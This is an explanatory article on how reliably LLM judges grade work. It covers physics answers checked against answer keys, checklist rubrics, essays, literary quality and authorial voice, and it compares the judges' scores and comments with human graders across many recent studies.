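The Durham researchers made the false solutions by having DeepSeek-V3.2 corrupt the correct ones, for instance by flipping a sign or doubling the main number. For the 652 answers that people had given full marks, the models withheld roughly 4% to 12% of the marks when given no solution or the correct one, and 29% to 60% when given a false one.

So the models relied heavily on the solution and often failed to detect that its physics was wrong, partly because the prompt told them to compare each answer strictly with it. But their reliance was not total, since correct answers still kept at least 40% of their marks on average and the models still ranked the answers much as people did. In practice, a mistake in an answer key can distort the marks while the rank correlation stays high enough to make the grading seem sound.

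Giving LLM judges a correct solution mainly helps them avoid passing wrong answers. Without a solution, all five models gave full marks to 13 answers that people had given zero, typically a plausible number from a faulty calculation. With the solution, this happened only twice. The opposite error, in which all five models gave zero to an answer that deserved full marks, rose from nine cases to 12. For example, one question asked how many yards longer a 100-metre pitch is than a 100-yard one, and the models rejected 9.361, although it is more exact than the textbook's 9.4. An answer key for an LLM judge should therefore state the acceptable range and any alternative answers, which a human marker would often accept without being told.

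Partial credit is even harder to grade. In *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading*, Sapkota and Murshed (2026) tested six model configurations on a discrete mathematics exam taken by 28 students. Gemini 3.1 Pro's totals correlated best with the human totals, but at only 0.58. A prompt that asked for more generous partial credit cut Gemini's average error from 12.7 points to 8.0, but the correlation fell to 0.34. With so few students, that fall could be due to chance. Still, the marks were far less reliable than one would expect in mathematics, perhaps because graders have to decide how much a half-right proof is worth.

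### Which properties, and whose judgment

Bavaresco and colleagues tested 11 models on JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of 20 datasets that covers many more kinds of judgment. For labels, they used Cohen's kappa, which, unlike the quadratic weighted version, treats every mismatch alike. GPT-4o had a kappa of 0.84 on judging which replies followed instructions, and 0.58 on a version with deliberately misleading replies. Its scores for the quality of reasoning in school mathematics problems had a rank correlation of 0.82 with people's.

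Agreement was much lower on how engaging a chat reply was, and it was negative on some safety judgments. Part of the safety result comes from refusals, which the researchers replaced with random answers. But checkability doesn't explain the whole pattern, because GPT-4o's kappa was only 0.34 on one dataset of grammaticality judgments, which seem to be a matter of rules.

Every model agreed more with non-experts than with experts on graded judgments. Bavaresco and colleagues suggest that both non-experts and models rely on surface features, while experts apply stricter standards from their field. They didn't test this, and the two groups mostly rated different material. The models also agreed with people more on human-written text than on machine-written text, which is a problem for researchers who mainly use judges to grade other models.

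All 11 models are now old, but newer studies also find large differences between tasks. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reports that agreement with experts ranged from 66% to 96% across 13 healthcare studies, with a median of 83%. Agreement also depends on how the expert reference is defined. In one of those studies, the same judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time, but with the majority of experts only 51%.

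### Splitting a grade into yes-or-no checks

A holistic rubric asks for one overall judgment, while an analytic rubric scores each criterion separately, a distinction that *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) takes from educational assessment. The simplest analytic rubric is a checklist. The judge answers yes or no to each check, and a program adds up the answers:

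$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i w_i v_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $v_i$ is 1 for a yes and 0 for a no, and $w_i$ is the weight of the check. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), a software framework for this kind of grading, also allows negative weights for faults, which reduce the total without raising the maximum.

Suppose a judge grades three short summaries of a medical trial:

| Check | Weight | Summary A | Summary B | Summary C |
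|---|---|---|---|---|
| States the question | 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Gives the number of patients | 1 | yes | no | yes |
| Reports the main result correctly | 2 | yes | yes | no |
| Names a limitation | 1 | yes | no | yes |
| Draws a conclusion that follows from the reported result | 5 | no | yes | yes |
| Score with equal weights | | 80% | 60% | 80% |
| Score with these weights | | 50% | 80% | 80% |

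With equal weights, A beats B, although A draws the wrong conclusion and B only leaves out two details. The weights correct that, but B and C now tie. C misreports the result and then reasons correctly from it. In an exam, 80% might be fair, because the student shouldn't lose marks twice for one mistake. For a doctor who relies on the summary, C is worse than no summary. No single weight can make the conclusion count only when the result is right, so the scoring needs an extra rule, such as a cap on the score when the result is wrong.

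A checklist also gives no credit for a good point that its author didn't foresee, and a barely adequate limitation gets the same yes as an excellent one. These losses are small when the task is to include certain facts, but larger when quality depends on how the parts work together, as in literary writing.

In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) used a dataset in which the same human experts had given chatbot replies an overall mark and answered yes-or-no questions about them. Ranking the replies by overall mark and by share of yeses produced orders that agreed only moderately, with a Kendall's tau of about 0.5.

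Splitting the grade into checks didn't help the judge there either. GPT-4o's agreement with the experts was 0.54 on the overall mark and 0.46 on the checks. Agreement fell to 0.17 when one prompt contained all the checks, because the model answered yes too often. A separate call for each check is therefore worth trying for checklists.

### How well judges answer the checks

Accuracy on single checks varies widely. In *Autorubric*, Gemini 3 Flash agreed with human graders on 78.0% of yes-or-no decisions about university chemistry answers, and on 80.7% after seeing five graded examples. A much smaller model that earlier researchers had trained on the task reached 86.8%. In *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini agreed with trained annotators on 95.4% of 3,864 checks, though all the answers came from one model.

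Small error rates add up over a checklist. If its mistakes are independent, a judge that is 95% accurate on each check gets all five right for 77% of pieces, while one that is 78% accurate does so for only 29%. Mistakes in opposite directions can cancel in the total, but a consistently strict judge's mistakes all lower it.

Overall agreement can also hide which way a judge errs. *MAM-AI* (2026), which tests a medical assistant for nurses and midwives, compares several judges with physicians on 6,853 checks. When physicians said that an answer met a criterion, gpt-oss-120b agreed 84.0% of the time and GPT-5 agreed 70.1% of the time. When physicians said that it didn't, gpt-oss-120b agreed 67.9% of the time and GPT-5 agreed 81.9% of the time. GPT-5 would therefore be better for finding faults, despite its lower overall agreement. Physicians also disagree with each other. In *JHealthBench-L*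 (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026), two physicians gave the same verdict on 75.6% of checks.

LLM judges seem to agree with humans more when they choose between two answers than between three. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), judges including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had a macro F1 of 0.72 to 0.76 against human yes-or-no verdicts, but 0.53 to 0.57 when the scale also had a level for partial credit. Macro F1 gives each possible answer equal weight and is 1 for perfect agreement. Part of the gap comes simply from having fewer answers to choose between.

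Splitting a grade into separately scored traits has worked less well. In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026), the older Llama 3.1 70B reached a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.60 on overall essay marks, but no more than 0.41 on traits in two other essay collections. Like the judges that marked learners' essays too low, it was harsh on grammar and conventions, even though those errors are easy to point to.

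Checklists have their clearest advantage when something is missing. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges scored a clinical note lower after a fact was removed, added or altered. Across eight judge designs, judges scored the flawed note below the original 79% to 94% of the time when a fact was added or altered, but only 50% to 63% of the time when one was removed, where guessing would give 50%.

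Rewording the prompt and having judges vote didn't solve the problem. Listing the facts in the consultation and checking the note for each one helped, but this method still detected only 24.6% of notes with omissions, with false alarms on 2.7% of complete notes. A single prompt that followed the same steps detected 36.9%, with false alarms on 6.2% of complete notes.

A fixed checklist also makes judges agree more with one another. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a set of unsolved biomedical questions, it raised the rank correlation between LLM judges from 0.35 to 0.82. But agreement doesn't prove that the judges are right. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), Han and Kim had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite the parts of a rubric on which five judges, including itself and GPT-6 Luna, disagreed most. On news summaries, the judges then agreed more with one another, but no more with human experts.

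### Ranking, flagging and awarding marks

Ranking requires the least evidence that a judge is accurate, because a judge that is too strict still gets the order right if it is equally strict with every system. Averaging each score over many answers makes ranking easier still. In *Autorubric*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash ranked three research systems in the same order, although they disagreed on 21.5% of individual checks. But Gemini gave one system 77% and Claude gave it 62%, so with a pass mark of 70% it would have passed with Gemini and failed with Claude.

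Hisada and colleagues found a similar contrast when they adapted American-made health checks for Japan instead of only translating them. The ranking of 18 models stayed much the same (Kendall's tau 0.82), but verdicts changed on 17.7% of the reworded checks. Regrading without any rewording changed 7.3% of verdicts.

Ranking individual pieces requires more evidence than ranking averages. A fair test compares the judge's order with people's on work of similar quality, since a wide mix of good and bad work makes any judge look better. Pairwise comparison may work better for close cases. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of how to grade legal answers, describes a study in which pairwise comparisons matched attorneys' ranking more closely than rubric scores did.

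An LLM judge with imperfect marks can still flag pieces for a person to check, as long as its errors are concentrated in the pieces it flags. The Durham study used disagreement between the five models to choose which answers to flag. On the school and textbook questions, the 20% of answers with the most disagreement contained 59% of the marking error. If people marked those answers, the average error on the rest would be 6.5% of the available marks, compared with 12.7% when the models marked everything.

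The same signal was weaker on the university exam questions and almost useless on the plots. On the essays, it did worse than picking scripts at random. Models that disagree can't all be right when a question has one right answer, but if several marks are defensible, disagreement is little help in finding the wrong ones. Disagreement can still identify hard cases. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), experts agreed with one another 93% of the time on texts where LLMs agreed, and 60% where LLMs disagreed.

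Before relying on flags, a user should measure what share of the errors they catch for a given amount of human checking, and compare that with checking a random selection of the same size. People should also keep checking some unflagged pieces, because the models can all make the same mistake. All five Durham models gave full marks to 13 wrong answers, and none of these would have been flagged.

An LLM judge needs the strongest evidence when its marks count towards students' results, because each student depends on one score. It must agree with an independent human mark as closely as a second qualified marker does on the same task, including near the pass mark and for different groups of students. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues, 2026) reports a related comparison on 631 German answers in economics and medicine. Replacing one human rater with an open-weight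 model kept or improved the raters' agreement on 91 of 103 criteria. This is encouraging, but it is the result for the best of 523 prompt configurations, and agreement fell on the other 12 criteria, so each criterion needs its own test. A total can also be reliable when some of the scores within it are not. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), a study of Korean writing, reliability was 0.82 for the readers' combined totals but only 0.23 for their scores for natural phrasing.

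The judge must also handle good answers that the rubric doesn't cover. German examination law forbids examiners from marking a defensible, well-argued solution as wrong or penalizing the same error twice. Nagl found no study that had tested automatic graders on either point. Nagl concludes that LLM judges are ready to give feedback and run benchmarks, but only to assist the examiner when a mark counts. England's exams regulator, Ofqual, doesn't allow AI to be the only marker. The EU's AI Act classes systems that evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk, and most of the resulting duties are due to apply from December 2027.

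## Judging style

"Style" can mean at least four things, and a judge that is good at one may be poor at another. Correctness is spelling, grammar and punctuation. Register is whether the language suits the occasion, such as formal wording in a legal letter. Literary quality is how good the text is as a piece of writing, and voice is what makes it sound like one particular author.

| Meaning of style | What a correct judgment would be |
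|---|---|
| Correctness | The errors that a careful proofreader would find, and no others |
| Register | Whether people who know the genre would find the language suitable for its readers and purpose |
| Literary quality | What a named group of readers prefers, as far as they agree |
| An author's voice | A higher score for the author's other work than for anyone else's |

Correctness comes closest to having answers a judge can look up, although a novelist may leave out commas on purpose. Literary quality depends entirely on readers, so a judge's score can be accurate for one audience and wrong for another. Voice is partly a matter of fact, because a particular author either wrote a text or didn't.

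LLM judges seem good at identifying a style. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), people and an LLM judge labelled the genre, style and tone of 100 stories, and the judge agreed with people slightly more than people agreed with one another. But a judge that recognises a comic tone may still be unable to tell whether the comedy works.

### Long essays and varied words

Some evidence suggests that LLM judges give too much credit for impressive language. Besides comparing marks, OPRAISE measured four features of the psychology essays: length, range of vocabulary, sentence complexity and how explicitly they connected ideas. One of its measures of vocabulary was the type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number of words.

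All four features had small but statistically significant relationships with the models' marks, and almost none with the human marks. Vocabulary range was the best predictor of the models' combined mark, with a small-to-medium effect. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6 contributed more to that effect than GPT-5.4 did.

In the University of Cambridge's news article, Deborah Talmi, who leads the project, says that relying on AI marks would favour "linguistic style over the substance of sound academic judgement". The data don't establish this. They show only an association between language and marks, because nobody changed the language of an essay to see whether its mark changed. Students who understand a subject well may also write longer essays with more technical terms, and the models may have given them higher marks for their understanding.

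As with compression, errors in the human marks make the contrast look larger than it is. But such errors only weaken a relationship without removing it, so the models probably respond to these features more than the examiners did. A test with some essays rewritten in plainer words could show why.

### A rubric that rewards correct writing

A preference for polished language can also come from the rubric. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, three human graders, all university students of Korean language and literature, marked six essays by school students and 24 by GPT-4o, Solar, Qwen2 and Llama 3.1. They used 16 criteria worth 100 points in total. The LLM essays averaged 71.79 points and the student essays 53.44. The table shows six of the criteria, with differences calculated before rounding.

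| Criterion | Maximum | Student essays | LLM essays | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling and standard usage | 10 | 5.28 | 10.00 | +4.72 |
| Suitable register | 5 | 1.39 | 4.86 | +3.47 |
| No unnecessary repetition of words | 5 | 4.22 | 4.17 | −0.06 |
| Creative wording | 10 | 1.39 | 0.64 | −0.75 |
| Natural Korean phrasing | 5 | 3.89 | 2.71 | −1.18 |
| Creative content | 10 | 4.44 | 1.39 | −3.06 |

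Spelling and register account for 8.19 points, or 44.7% of the gap. Part of this is due to the rubric, which gives half of its points to expression, whereas the national framework that the graders adapted gives it 10 out of 45. The rubric also awards full marks for spelling to any essay with errors in fewer than 1% of its words, and all three graders gave every LLM essay those marks.

The rubric's weights don't fully explain the LLM essays' lead, though. Without those two criteria, the LLM essays would still lead by about 10 points out of 85, mainly because the graders found them better organised and better supported with evidence. When the researchers gave content, organisation and expression equal weight, the student essays still came last. While scoring each essay, the graders also guessed whether a student or an LLM had written it, which may have influenced their scores.

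Giving more weight to creativity and natural phrasing would help the students, but it would make the total less reliable because the graders disagreed about natural phrasing. One put every model above the students, and another did the reverse. The scale probably contributed to this disagreement, since it describes only two scores for that criterion, 5 for "appropriate" and 0 for "inappropriate".

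An LLM judge that copied these graders perfectly would also prefer the LLM essays, and nearly half of that preference would come from spelling and register. It is therefore worth checking how many points the rubric gives for polish before blaming a judge for rewarding it.

### A word repeated on purpose

Suppose a rubric has a criterion called "varied vocabulary", and a judge has to apply it to three versions of a short passage:

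| Version | Passage | Type-token ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate repetition | She kept the house. She kept the keys, the coats, the letters nobody had answered. She kept his side of the bed made. By spring the house was keeping her. | 0.67 |
| Varied words | She retained the house. She saved the keys, the coats, the letters nobody had answered. She left his side of the bed made. By spring the house was keeping her. | 0.73 |
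| Careless repetition | She kept the house. The house had keys in it, and the house had coats, and letters nobody had answered. His side of the bed was still made, and by spring the house was hard for her. | 0.68 |

The first version uses "kept" three times so that "keeping" can reverse its meaning in the last sentence. The second version varies its words more, but its last sentence no longer responds to anything before it. The third repeats "house" for no reason, yet its type-token ratio is almost the same as the first version's.

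If a judge gives the second version the highest score, the fault is in the rubric. The judge has applied the criterion correctly, and a human examiner following the same instruction would give the same score.

If the criterion penalises only *unnecessary* repetition, as the Korean one does, the first version should get full marks and the third should lose some. If the judge marks both down, it is counting repeated words. If it marks neither down, it is accepting any repetition as deliberate. Both errors are the judge's fault. A teacher can run this check with a few passages from the kind of writing the judge will grade. A comment that points out the repeated word may help the writer more than the score does.

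Readers don't seem to value varied vocabulary for its own sake. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) compared people's ratings of 200 short stories with a measure of lexical variety that corrects for length. Stories with more varied words tended to get slightly lower ratings for originality and surprise, though the differences could be due to chance.

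### Predicting which story readers prefer

Researchers usually test judgments of literary quality with pairs of texts, because a judge then only has to pick the one that readers preferred. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) uses 2,480 pairs of stories from a Reddit forum where people write in response to prompts. The correct answer in each pair is the story with more upvotes. The researchers kept only pairs in which that story was posted later, so it hadn't had more time to collect votes. They also removed pairs until the longer story won about as often as the shorter one.

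Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best untrained judge, choosing correctly 73% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 reached 71%, GPT-4.1 reached 70% and Llama-3.1-8B reached 58%. Fein and colleagues also trained small models on 43,827 other pairs from the same forum, and the best of these reached 78%. The trained models' accuracy fell to 72% when they reasoned before choosing.

These figures reflect more than prose style. When Fein and colleagues read 50 of the pairs, they found that the winning stories often had a twist or a good joke, while many losing stories were dry or confusing. They didn't measure how often individual Reddit readers would agree with the votes, so we don't know how close 78% is to the best possible result.

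*Beyond Correctness* (2025) introduced a stricter test called WritingPreferenceBench. It contains 1,800 pairs of texts written by 20 language models in eight genres. Two thirds of the pairs are in English and the rest are in Chinese. The researchers removed texts with serious errors and pairs with large differences in length. Trained annotators scored each text from 0 to 3 for creative quality. A pair stayed in the set if at least two of three annotators preferred the same text and the scores differed by at least one point.

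The table gives the share of correct choices for some of the judges. A reward model is a model trained to predict which texts people will prefer.

| Judge | Type | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | Reward model | 81.8% | 73.3% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | Reward model | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | Reward model | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| Doubao-1.5-Pro | Untrained judge | 68.7% | 62.5% |
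| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Untrained judge | 65.7% | 62.7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Untrained judge | 61.0% | 56.0% |
| o3 | Untrained judge | 48.1% | 42.0% |

The 14 untrained judges averaged 53.9%, barely better than guessing, but there were real differences among them. Doubao-1.5-Pro was clearly better than chance. o3's 42.0% on 600 Chinese pairs is too low to be due to chance, so its choices probably followed a consistent pattern that differed from the annotators' preferences.

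The researchers attribute the success of the best reward model to the reasoning it writes before it chooses. Their own results make that doubtful. The 81.8% belongs to one model in one language, and the three reward models that reason averaged about 65% over both languages. Among the untrained judges, reasoning gave no consistent advantage, and in LitBench it made the trained models worse. Four reward models that give a score without reasoning averaged 52.7%. (Two of the four have almost identical English results in every genre, which looks like a copying error.)

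The judges may still have been able to identify some of the preferred texts by length, since the preferred English texts varied about three times as much in length as the rejected ones. The researchers emphasise that the judges were unstable across genres. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, scored 80.0% on English poetry and 34.8% on English scripts. Judging by the percentages, each of those genres has only about 25 pairs, so swings of ten points would be normal.

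Both sets of pairs are still in use. *EnGRICH* (2026) uses LitBench to test judges trained on people's written critiques, and *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reuses 263 pairs from WritingPreferenceBench. The judges in the original tests date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may do better.

### How far expert readers agree

Votes and preferences don't show whether experts would agree. In 2024, Chakrabarty and colleagues had experts judge stories using 14 yes-or-no tests of fluency, flexibility, originality and elaboration. According to *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), the experts agreed with each other with a kappa of 0.41 overall and between 0.27 and 0.66 on individual tests. The judgments of ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 barely correlated with the experts'.

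Disagreement between the experts can't fully explain the models' failure to match them. *When Reasoning Supervision Hurts* (2026) notes that the experts agreed strongly once the tests were combined. These models are very old, however. The same survey describes a 2026 comparison of three judges on 200 stories, using criteria based on a theory of plot. Gemini 3 Flash did best, and agreement with people was fair to moderate.

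### High scores for AI stories

Tutone and colleagues found that an LLM judge rated AI stories far higher than human readers did. They took 100 human stories from one Reddit forum and had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral Large 3 write 20 stories each. The judge, Llama 3.3 70B, and 115 people rated the stories from 1 to 5 on eleven qualities, without any information about who had written them.

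| Quality | People: human stories | People: AI stories | Judge: human stories | Judge: AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |

People rated the AI and human stories similarly overall, although they rated the AI stories significantly higher for authenticity and elaboration. The judge rated the AI stories higher on all eleven qualities. On six of them, including creativity and originality, it gave every AI story a 5, so those scores couldn't rank the AI stories. Its rankings of the human stories agreed little with people's, with a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise.

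Noisy human ratings probably explain some of this, since each story had only about two raters. Machine translation is another problem, because it could easily remove the differences in style that the study was meant to detect. Gemini 3 Pro had translated the human stories, readers could choose between English and Italian, and 91% of them were native Italian speakers.

The judge also seemed to give higher scores to predictable text. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model, and the judge's scores for all eleven qualities fell as perplexity rose. The relationship was moderately strong even for originality, which the prompt defined as statistical rarity. But people's ratings also fell slightly as perplexity rose, perhaps because unpredictable stories can be hard to follow. Within the AI stories alone, the judge's scores rose very slightly with perplexity, so predictability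 can't fully explain its high scores.

Tutone and colleagues call the result a self-preference bias, but the judge, Llama 3.3, wrote none of the stories. The study is better evidence that this judge favours AI writing in general than that judges favour their own writing. It also tested only one judge, an old model.

### Recognising an author's voice

Testing whether a judge can recognise an author's voice is easier, because the researcher knows who wrote each text. In *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content*, Abbas (2025) gave GPT-4o 500 words by a human author and two possible continuations, one by the same author and one by GPT-4o or Llama 70B. The test used 100 passages from each of six kinds of text, and Abbas compared GPT-4o with a small program that picks the continuation whose style is mathematically closer to the opening.

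| Text | GPT-4o, against its own continuation | Program, against GPT-4o's continuation | GPT-4o, against Llama's continuation | Program, against Llama's continuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 68% | 82% | 85% | 81% |
| Fiction | 96% | 70% | 100% | 67% |
| Academic articles | 73% | 55% | 87% | 55% |
| Podcast transcripts | 33% | 100% | 50% | 100% |

GPT-4o was almost perfect on fiction, but on podcast transcripts it chose its own continuation over the speaker's real words two thirds of the time. Overall, it was also less accurate at telling real text from its own continuations than from Llama's, while the program did equally well on both. This hints that GPT-4o favors its own writing, though its imitations may have been better than Llama's in ways the program doesn't measure.

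The prompt specified that one continuation came from an AI, so GPT-4o could succeed by spotting AI text without recognising the author. A harder test would compare continuations by two human authors.

*PersonalBench* (Sawant, 2026) included that comparison. Sawant took old posts by 50 bloggers and asked GLM-4 32B whether the same person could have written two texts. Qwen3 32B wrote posts on the bloggers' topics, either with no information about the blogger's style or with one of three kinds of help, such as sample posts.

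| Text compared with a blogger's post | Judge answers "same author" |
|---|---|
| Another post by the same blogger | 30% |
| A post by a different blogger | 7% |
| AI post with no information about the blogger's style | 22% |
| AI post with help to imitate the blogger | 29% to 36% |

The judge could tell bloggers apart to some extent, but it missed 70% of the pairs of posts that were by the same blogger. If half of all pairs of human posts were by the same blogger, it would be right about 62% of the time. It accepted AI imitations of a blogger about as often as the blogger's own writing.

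LUAR, a model that other researchers had trained to recognise authors, gave a very different result. It scores how similar two sets of posts are in style. Posts by the same blogger averaged 0.756 and posts by different bloggers averaged 0.626, while the AI posts scored only 0.484 to 0.508 against the bloggers they were meant to match. By this measure, the imitations resembled their targets less than different bloggers resembled one another. LUAR had an advantage over the judge because it compared five posts with five, while the judge compared one with one.

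LUAR measures more than whether a text is AI-written. In the companion paper *Theory-Grounded Evaluation Exposes the Authorship Gap in LLM Personalization* (Sawant, 2026), LUAR compared AI posts with one another and separated those imitating the same blogger from those imitating different bloggers very well. The imitations' low scores could still be partly due to their being AI-written. Neither paper asked people whether the imitations sounded right.

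Asking the judge to list an author's traits worked no better. GLM-4 read ten posts by each blogger and wrote five yes-or-no questions about traits of the blogger's style. When it repeated the task, fewer than two of the five questions recurred on average. The blogger's own posts matched 43% of the traits, other bloggers' posts matched 39%, and AI posts written from a description of the blogger's style matched 54%. Sawant's explanation is that an LLM produced both the description and the questions by picking out what seemed distinctive, so the AI posts exaggerated the traits the judge checked for.

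Wording from the original text can also mislead a judge. When Sawant gave the writing model the first sentence of the real post instead of a neutral summary, the judge labelled 50% of the AI posts that had no other help as "same author", compared with 22% with the summary. According to *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025), studies of personalised writing usually rely on LLM judges to measure how closely the style matches. Those studies' claims of success need support from a separate test of authorship.

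### Do training and samples solve the problem?

One could argue that untrained judges are the wrong tool for grading style. A judge could learn literary taste from thousands of readers' choices, or a voice from samples of it, without anyone having to describe either.

*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for this reply by measuring how much of readers' taste written criteria can capture. For stories from the same Reddit forum, the researchers used several automated methods to find criteria that predict upvotes, such as whether the rhythm holds when someone reads the story aloud. An LLM scored each story on these criteria, and a small model learned to predict the votes from the scores. A second model also learned from the text of the stories.

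The researchers measured success by AUC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen popular story a higher score than a randomly chosen less popular one. Guessing gives 0.5. Increasing the number of criteria from 8 to 144 raised the AUC from 0.607 to 0.665, and the researchers estimate that further criteria would raise it to only 0.668. The model that read the stories reached 0.79, or about 0.73 after they removed clues unrelated to quality. The criteria captured between 57% and 72% of that model's improvement over guessing.

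When the two models chose different stories, readers preferred the choice of the model that had read the text 1.5 times as often as the other model's choice. So even a very long rubric misses some of what readers like. Two people who examined texts that the criteria had underrated often noticed clear writing, a twist or a fresh idea, but often struggled to describe these qualities further. Across the study's seven fields, criteria predicted the choices of editors and prize juries better than they predicted public votes.

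But a trained judge learns one audience's taste, along with any accidental patterns in the data. Fein and colleagues found that a model trained on less carefully filtered Reddit pairs strongly preferred longer stories. They also had their best trained judge rank 64 new stories by GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o for each of 40 prompts, then asked people to compare the top-ranked story with the bottom-ranked one. People chose the top-ranked story 57% of the time and the bottom-ranked one 41% of the time. Training helped, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance, but 57% to 41% is a small margin between the top and bottom of a list of 64. The 78% on LitBench therefore doesn't carry over to AI stories or to readers outside Reddit.

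Samples of an author's work can teach a model a style. *Fabula* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Chakrabarty and colleagues in which models trained on particular writers' works produced short prose in those writers' styles, according to judges with postgraduate-level training in writing who didn't know the source. But a model that can imitate a style may still be unable to judge an imitation. The models in that study were also trained on the writers' works, whereas most people who use an LLM judge can only put a few samples in the prompt. Sawant's judge had samples of each blogger's writing and still recognised few genuine matches.

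Anyone who wants to rely on samples can test them first. The test needs passages by the author that the judge hasn't seen, passages by other people on similar topics, and some AI imitations. If the judge doesn't score the author's own passages clearly above the rest, its score for a new text is weak evidence about voice. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) adds that researchers should examine what the imitations are like, including why one model seems to mimic a style better than another. The equivalent test for literary quality compares the judge's choices with recent choices by the intended readers. The judge should agree with those readers about as often as they agree with each other.

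## When the comments are worth more than the number

A judge that can't reliably score voice or literary quality may still make useful comments on a draft. The writer can reread the passage a comment refers to and decide whether the comment is right, which a score alone doesn't allow.

Suppose two students write about whether their school should start an hour later. An LLM judge gives both drafts a 7 out of 10 and adds a comment to each:

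| | Draft A | Draft B |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 7 | 7 |
| Place | Third paragraph | Last paragraph |
| Reason | It claims that grades rose at another school, but the figure it cites is for attendance | The reader learns only here that the writer opposes the change |
| Proposed change | Find a figure for grades, or claim only that attendance rose | State the position in the first paragraph |

The scores are the same, but the students have different work to do. The writer of draft A can check the source to see whether the figure is for attendance. The writer of draft B can agree that the position comes late and still leave it there, because the draft weighs both sides before choosing one.

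A judge's stated reason can also show that its score is wrong. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026), an LLM judge scored how faithful interpretations were to what people had said. It gave low scores to interpretations that human raters found accurate, and its explanations often cited information "not explicitly stated". Interpretation requires inference, so a researcher who sees that the judge penalised it can ignore the low score.

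Graders may also agree on a fault and disagree on how many marks to deduct for it. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes a Thai bar exam answer that didn't name Section 1023/1, the exception that decides the case. Two human examiners and Claude 4.6 Opus all noticed the omission. One examiner gave the answer 1.0, Claude gave it 5.5, and the other examiner, who thought the section was implicit, gave it 7.0. The candidate could learn what to fix from any of the three comments, but the scores range from very poor to good.

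### Comments by people and by models

Models write far more comments than people do. *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* compares model and human assessments of 141 literature reviews by graduate students writing in English as a second language. Human experts scored each review from 1 to 10 on nine criteria and could add comments. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3 70B did the same, with either one prompt for all nine criteria or a separate prompt for each. The table covers the three experts who marked the most reviews.

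| Grader | Criteria with a comment | Tokens per comment | Problems per comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert B | 24% | 104 | 3.8 |
| Expert C | 100% | 62 | 1.3 |
| Expert F | 90% | 47 | 1.3 |
| GPT-4o, one prompt | 100% | 65 | 2.1 |
| GPT-4o, separate prompts | 100% | 381 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, separate prompts | 100% | 571 | 8.2 |
| Llama 3 70B, separate prompts | 100% | 399 | 6.4 |

With separate prompts, the models also offered concrete corrections more often than the experts did on eight of the nine criteria. The exception was the choice of sources, where a correction is hard to give. The models' scores agreed more with one another than with the experts' scores.

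More comments aren't necessarily more helpful. With separate prompts, GPT-4o listed about 55 problems per review, and its comments were longer than the average review. An LLM counted the problems, with people checking samples of the counting, and it judged most of the corrections relevant. But the study doesn't measure whether the problems were the important ones or whether the comments helped anyone revise.

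Length alone can reveal that a model wrote a comment. In the OPRAISE study, human comments on psychology essays averaged 100 to 200 words, and AI comments were three to eight times as long. In focus groups, 14 staff and 11 students struggled to tell human comments from AI comments of equal length. Once they knew the source, they disagreed about which were better. Some preferred longer and more detailed comments, while others thought these might be off-putting. OPRAISE reports no ratings from before and after people learned the source, so it can't show whether knowing the source changed anyone's opinion.

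Students can care where their feedback comes from even when they can't tell. Some said they would feel "cheated" if AI marked their work. One worried that a student who got terrible feedback from an AI might feel that "their work hasn't been received by anyone of importance".

Better scores don't guarantee better comments either. In *MAGIC*, Jordan, Yin and colleagues (2025) had a small open model grade and comment on five traits of an essay separately, then combined the results in a further call. On 48 practice essays for the GRE, a US graduate admissions test, agreement with the official scores rose for all four models they tried. With Gemma 3 12B, quadratic weighted kappa rose from 0.68 to 0.81.

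They then used another model, o4-mini, to compare the AI comments with the published human commentaries. The table shows how often o4-mini judged Gemma 3 12B's comments better than the human ones.

| Question | One ordinary prompt | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|
| Better at showing weaknesses | 58% | 80% |
| Better at showing strengths | 67% | 53% |
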